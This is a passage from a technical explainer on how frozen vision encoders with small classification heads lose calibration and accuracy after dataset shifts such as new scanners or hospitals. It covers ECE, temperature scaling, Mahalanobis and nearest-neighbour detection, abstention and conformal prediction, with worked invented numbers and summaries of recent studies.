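Random errors did little harm because they largely canceled out over many images, but the labeling models' errors were systematic. If a model labels "boat" whenever an image contains water, the concept layer learns to detect water and label it "boat". Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present. Its concept accuracy was still 85%, probably because most concepts are absent from any one image, so "absent" is usually right.

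Debole and colleagues found a similar problem on Shapes3d, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. When CLIP labeled a concept as present, it was right 32% of the time on average, and it detected 30% of the concepts that were present. Grounding DINO's figures were 97% and 90% on CUB but only 18% and 64% on Shapes3d. The concepts were mostly basic colors and shapes, which must have appeared in the models' pretraining data, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar style of the images caused the errors. A Label-free CBM trained with CLIP's labels still reached an F1 score of 0.96 at recognizing the target object.

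In both studies, the pretraining gap affected the labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained the encoder itself on Elements images, so their test doesn't show what happens when a frozen encoder lacks features for the concepts. None of these studies tested CLIP's concept scores on skin photographs or X-rays, and results on synthetic shapes can't show how large the errors would be on those images.

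A developer can check the model's concept scores by comparing them with a specialist's labels for a few hundred images. Testing the concepts with a fixed rule is harder in medicine, because few diagnoses follow from a list of visible signs in the way that a red striped square is defined by being red, striped and square.

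## Whether the system signals that it is failing

A wrong answer does less harm when it comes with low confidence, because someone can then check it. But after a change of scanner or hospital, a head's confidence often stays high while its accuracy falls. Developers can also try to detect unfamiliar images directly, but the system may handle some of them well and fail on images that look ordinary.

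### Confidence without a good match

A classification head usually turns its class scores s into probabilities with the softmax function,

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

and the highest probability is its confidence. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the head has to divide them among the classes it knows. A head that learned to tell tumors from normal tissue does this even for a photograph of a dog.

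Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between class scores. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 94%, and so do scores of −6, −9 and −10. An image that matches every class badly can therefore get the same confidence as one that matches a class well. With a linear probe, the differences also grow as the features move away from the boundary between classes. At ten times the distance, a difference of 2 becomes 20, and a two-class probe's confidence rises from 88% to almost 100%, even if no training image is nearby.

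Normalization in the encoder can also make unfamiliar images harder to detect. Most vision transformers end with a step that subtracts the average of a vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Every 768-number vector then has length √768, or about 27.7, before the network applies a learned scale and offset that are the same for all images. This step keeps features from growing without limit, but it also removes differences in length that might have revealed an unfamiliar image. The image's vector can then differ from others only in direction, and its direction may be close to that of ordinary images.

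### Expected calibration error

A head is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts N predictions into bins by confidence:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |acc_b − conf_b|.

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, acc_b is the share that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. The table shows 100 invented predictions at each of two hospitals.

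| Bin (invented data) | Predictions | Average confidence | Right at home | Right at new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence below 80% | 40 | 0.70 | 26 (0.65) | 20 (0.50) |
| Confidence of 80% or more | 60 | 0.95 | 54 (0.90) | 36 (0.60) |

At the home hospital, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.05. At the new hospital, it is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.29. The system reports the same confidences at both hospitals, so its output does not show that accuracy has dropped from 80% to 56%.

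A system with a low ECE isn't necessarily useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a predictor that ignores the image and always outputs how common each class is can still be calibrated. Many studies therefore also report the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, which penalizes both miscalibrated and uninformative predictions.

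### Calibration after a shift

In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) trained linear probes on 15 frozen encoders to sort white blood cells into five types. The encoders included DINOv2, CLIP and several made for blood or tissue, and all the training images came from one dataset. On held-out images from that dataset, the average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.004. On three datasets from other laboratories and scanners, it was 0.35, and F1 scores were 34% to 72% lower. The results on the original dataset may be slightly too good, because images of one patient's cells could be in both the training and test sets.

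The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides every score by one number T before the softmax. The developer chooses T using labeled images. A value above 1 lowers the confidence, and no value changes the predicted class. Temperature scaling works well when new images resemble the ones used to choose T. *CRS-Bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that this and similar corrections reduced the ECE of frozen medical and general encoders by 54% to 77%. For DINOv2 on retinal photographs, the ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.034.

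Temperature scaling fitted on home data does little to improve calibration after a shift. In *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026) trained small MLP heads on retinal photographs from India and tested them on photographs from France. Their results are in the retinal row below, where the home ECE already includes temperature scaling.

| Images and shift | ECE at home | ECE after shift | ECE after shift, with home temperature |
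|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cells, other laboratories | 0.004 | 0.348 | 0.315 |
| Satellite images with added cloud, satellite encoders | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Satellite images with added cloud, general encoders | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |
| Retinal photographs, other country | 0.014–0.022 | – | 0.086–0.149 |

The blood-cell heads were already calibrated on images from the source they were trained on, so the best temperature for those images was about 1 and barely changed the heads' confidence. Those images contain no information about how much accuracy will fall on images from other sources.

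The retinal heads also performed almost identically on images from their training source, with AUCs of 0.980 to 0.985. On French images, the AUC was 0.915 with MedSigLIP and 0.697 with RETFound, even though RETFound was trained on 1.6 million retinal images. MedSigLIP received four times as many pixels, which may explain part of its lead. The share of patients who needed a referral was also lower in France (26% versus 41%), which can worsen calibration even if the features work equally well in both places.

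Lehmann and colleagues found overconfidence in almost all of their 16 frozen encoders. Under medium cloud, the third of five levels, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Averaging five separately trained probes helped somewhat. A Gaussian-process probe, which also models uncertainty about its weights, roughly halved the expected calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

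A system that does well on images from new collections may still be relying on shortcuts. In *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, Valerio and Ticona (2026) put linear heads on six frozen encoders, and five of the six systems identified every case of foot-and-mouth disease in photographs from other collections. But when Valerio and Ticona shrank each photograph to sixteen colored blocks, too coarse to show a blister, a simple classifier still recognized two thirds of the foot-and-mouth cases. The new collections may share the old ones' shortcuts, in which case the results would stay good until the systems met images where those shortcuts fail.

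A shift can reduce the ECE if a system is underconfident to begin with. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports this for recent ImageNet classifiers, which are complete networks rather than small heads on frozen encoders. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. As the images became more corrupted, accuracy fell toward the stated confidence. Temperature scaling fitted on unshifted images removed the initial underconfidence, and on the most heavily corrupted images it raised the ECE of another model, EVA, by 0.034.

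### Frozen or fine-tuned

Evidence on whether fine-tuning would improve calibration under a shift is mostly indirect. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested eight tasks with real shifts, such as new scanners and stains. Networks fine-tuned from encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. This shows the value of pretraining, but comparing fine-tuning with freezing would require a third group of networks with frozen encoders. Lehmann and colleagues tested only frozen encoders and left the question open.

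Freezing the encoder doesn't by itself preserve calibration. CoOp, for example, keeps CLIP's encoders frozen and trains only the vectors that replace the words of its text prompt. *M-PFT* (2026) reports that on classes absent from training, CoOp had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.126, compared with 0.044 for CLIP without prompt training.

Partial adaptation can improve or worsen calibration. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tests a medical model that answers questions about images, a much larger system than an encoder with a small head. On chest X-rays from an unfamiliar source, the original model was 78.7% accurate, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.159. Applying LoRA to all 34 layers lowered accuracy to 66.2% and raised the ECE to 0.269, while applying it more selectively raised accuracy to 91.4% and lowered the ECE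 to between 0.10 and 0.13. Because calibration and accuracy moved together, much of the difference in calibration may come from how well each version learned the task.

### Correcting the confidence at a new site

Fitting the temperature T on a few labeled images from the new site improves calibration far more than fitting it on data from the original site. Sharma and Tapadiva fitted T on small samples of blood cell images from each new dataset and tested it on the rest of that dataset.

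| Labeled images from the new dataset | ECE |
|---|---|
| None, no correction | 0.351 |
| None, temperature from home | 0.308 |
| 4 | 0.165 |
| 8 | 0.124 |
| 16 | 0.100 |
| 32 | 0.088 |
| All | 0.074 |

The predicted classes stay the same, so the system makes as many mistakes as before, but its confidence now reflects them better.

Without labels, a developer can try to correct the features instead. The simplest method subtracts the new site's average feature vector and divides by its standard deviations. This can lower F1 if one class dominates. When most of the cells are neutrophils, as in ordinary blood, the average mainly describes neutrophils, and subtracting it removes part of what identifies them. F1 fell by 0.07 with such a mix. Sharma and Tapadiva therefore average the features within each predicted class, then give every class equal weight. This raised F1 by 0.059 on average across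 18 test conditions, and with the home temperature it reduced the ECE from 0.348 to 0.254. The correction depends on the predicted classes being roughly right, and the remaining error is large.

Roschewitz and colleagues suggest a different method that also needs nothing from the new site. They added texture photographs, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the images used to choose T, about one for every ten ordinary images. This improved calibration under shift but sometimes worsened it on images from the original site. They tested complete networks, so the method may work differently with a frozen encoder.

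### Detecting unfamiliar images

Instead of relying on the head's confidence, a detector can measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class,

D(z) = minₖ √((z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)),

where μₖ is the average feature vector of class k and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes the distance relative to normal variation. If one feature usually varies by 10 and another by 1, and the two are independent, a difference of 5 counts as 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. The developer might set the threshold so that 95% of held-out images from home pass, which means accepting false alarms on the other 5%.

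The formula assumes that every class has a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that real features often violate this assumption, and that scaling each feature vector to length 1 first improves detection across many encoders. Scaling also improves detection of pure noise, so the original formula can miss some images that look nothing like photographs. *MahaVar* (2026) adds a term for how much an image's distances to the classes vary.

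Nearest-neighbor detection makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. It measures the distance from an image's features to those of the k-th closest training image. The developer chooses k. The system has to store the training features, but for CLS tokens that takes little space.

Unfamiliar images are easiest to detect when they are of another kind altogether, such as a chest X-ray sent to a bird classifier, because DINO-type and CLIP-type encoders should usually give X-rays and bird photographs very different features. Detection is harder when the images are of the same kind but come from another site, and standard benchmarks do little to test this. *MahaVar*, for instance, uses the OpenOOD benchmark, which has "near" and "far" test sets, but even the near sets contain photographs of other classes rather than the same classes from a new camera.

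Images from a new site usually have recognizably different features. Sharma and Tapadiva trained linear classifiers on features from 11 frozen encoders to identify which of four datasets a blood cell came from. Accuracy was 99.0% to 100%, and the cell types were equally common in each dataset, so the classifiers couldn't rely on the mix of cells. In pathology, de Jong and colleagues found that for nine of ten encoders, a patch's 200 nearest neighbors shared its medical center more often than its cancer type. Patches from a new center are therefore likely to lie apart from the training patches. But in both tests the researchers had images from every site. A detector built before deployment has images only from the training sites, so its detection rate could be much lower.

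### When distance and failure disagree

A detector that uses the same features as the head can't detect a difference the encoder has discarded. If the encoder f produces the same features for two images, so that f(x₁) = f(x₂), the detector assigns both the same distance and the head gives both the same answer.

Results from Lehmann and colleagues suggest that something like this happens in practice. They measured how well encoders preserved the arrangement of a set of images in feature space after the images were corrupted, with 1 meaning no change. Encoders pretrained on satellite images scored 0.82, and those pretrained on photographs scored 0.61. Yet the satellite encoders lost just as much accuracy and were more overconfident. The score can stay high if all the features move together, though a distance-based detector might still detect that shift. The two groups also differ in architecture,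 so the pretraining images may not be the cause.

A second detector can use other information, such as features from an earlier layer or a different encoder, the image's brightness and sharpness, or the scanner model recorded in the file. None of these helps when only the pairing of cue and label has changed, because each image still looks familiar. Monitoring the output can also miss changes, as it did when concept scores swapped places and their entropy stayed the same.

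The opposite error is a false alarm, where the features differ strongly but the task still succeeds. Joint training worked on two microscopy datasets that a linear probe could separate perfectly. In the blood-cell study, how easily a classifier could identify the dataset was unrelated to how much F1 fell (rank correlation −0.09). On one dataset, DINOv2-B still recognized 82% of lymphocytes, while DinoBloom-B recognized only 16% and mistook most of the rest for neutrophils, even though DinoBloom was made for blood cells and its pretraining data included that dataset. The new scanner would have justified an alarm equally for both encoders, despite this large difference in lymphocyte recognition.

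### Abstaining when unsure

In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other images to a person. This works better the more reliably wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones. Temperature scaling hardly improves that separation. In a two-class system, it never changes the order of the images by confidence, so abstaining on the least confident tenth removes the same images at every temperature. It does change how many images fall below a fixed threshold such as 90%.

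*Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that most research on abstention assumes that images in use resemble the training images. When they don't, ranking answers by confidence can become unreliable. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tests this on increasingly corrupted photographs and on tissue slides from a different hospital. As the images differed more from the training images, selective accuracy (accuracy on the answers the system doesn't withhold) fell further below what a perfect ranking would achieve, because more of the confident answers were wrong.

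On satellite images, Lehmann and colleagues found that the accuracy gained by dropping the least confident 10% of predictions shrank toward zero as corruption increased. This is partly because lower accuracy limits the possible gain. If every dropped prediction were wrong, accuracy would rise from a to a/0.9, a gain of a/9. That is about 9 points at 84% accuracy but less than 4 at 34%. Confidence also became worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. A measure of the gap from a perfect ranking rose from 0.038 on clear images to 0.187 with medium cloud.

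If a system gets two thirds of the images wrong, abstaining on a tenth of them still leaves most of its answers wrong. At that point, the developer needs to notice that the system is failing across the whole site, and confidence scores for individual images aren't designed to show that.

### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The developer needs n labeled images that the head has not trained on. For each image, the method records 1 − p, where p is the probability the head gave to the right class. To cover the right label at least 90% of the time, it sets the cutoff q to the kth smallest of these values, where k is 0.9(n + 1) rounded up. For a new image, the set contains every class to which the head gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

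With 99 images, q is the 90th smallest value. If q is 0.8, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.2. An image with class probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gets the first two labels.

The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. The new image's value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it falls in the first 90 at least 90% of the time. The head doesn't have to be calibrated, although a poor head produces larger prediction sets.

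A shift breaks this assumption. If the head gives the right class a probability below 0.2 on 40% of images from a new scanner, the sets contain the right label only 60% of the time. The sets may also get smaller, which suggests more certainty, because an overconfident head often leaves just one label in the set. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tests 100 environments that mix 26 kinds of image in different proportions. Coverage varied more with the standard method than with one that adapts to the mix.

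The guarantee is also an average over all images. In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024), three conformal methods covered the worst ImageNet class only 41% to 48% of the time with a small DINO encoder and 42% to 56% with CLIP (ViT-B), even without any shift. Chance makes these figures look somewhat worse than they are, because they are the lowest among 1,000 classes, each with few test images. A rare disease could still have far lower coverage than the guaranteed average. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) examines this problem for CLIP and SigLIP when the images or the class names change.

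One way to repair the guarantee is to give more weight to calibration images that resemble those at the new site. This requires some overlap between the images from the two sites. If a classifier can tell the sites apart almost perfectly, as in the blood-cell study, hardly any home images resemble the new ones, and the weights become useless. Collecting a new calibration set at the new site is safer. For 90% coverage, the method needs at least nine labeled images, but with so few, the actual coverage depends heavily on which images the developer picks.

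### What requires labels from the place of use

| Check or correction | Images needed from the place of use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training features | Unlabeled | Can't tell harmless differences from harmful ones |
| Average confidence | Unlabeled | Can stay high as accuracy falls |
| Temperature from home | None | Rarely fits after a shift |
| New temperature | Labeled | Leaves the wrong answers wrong |
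| ECE or accuracy | Labeled | Imprecise with few images |
| Abstention threshold from home | None | Accuracy on the accepted images is unknown without labels |
| Conformal sets with a valid guarantee | Labeled | Coverage is only an average |

Unlabeled images can sometimes help a developer choose between encoders. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray encoders at new hospitals, and its rankings have a rank correlation of up to 0.943 with the true order. But a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best encoder is good enough.

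Such methods can also depend on an unstated assumption about how common each class is. Sharma and Tapadiva tried choosing the encoder whose predictions were spread most evenly over the cell types. This picked the best encoder when the types were equally common. With realistic or otherwise uneven mixes, the chosen encoder's F1 was 0.25 to 0.37 below the best encoder's, and choosing by accuracy on images like the training images worked better. Average confidence was almost unrelated to F1 even when the types were equally common.

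A small labeled sample is therefore hard to replace. With 32 images and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 7 percentage points, so the sample would reveal a collapse from 99% to 60% but could easily miss a drop of 5 points. The sample has to come from the images the site ordinarily receives, because choosing clear or interesting cases would give the wrong accuracy and the wrong temperature.
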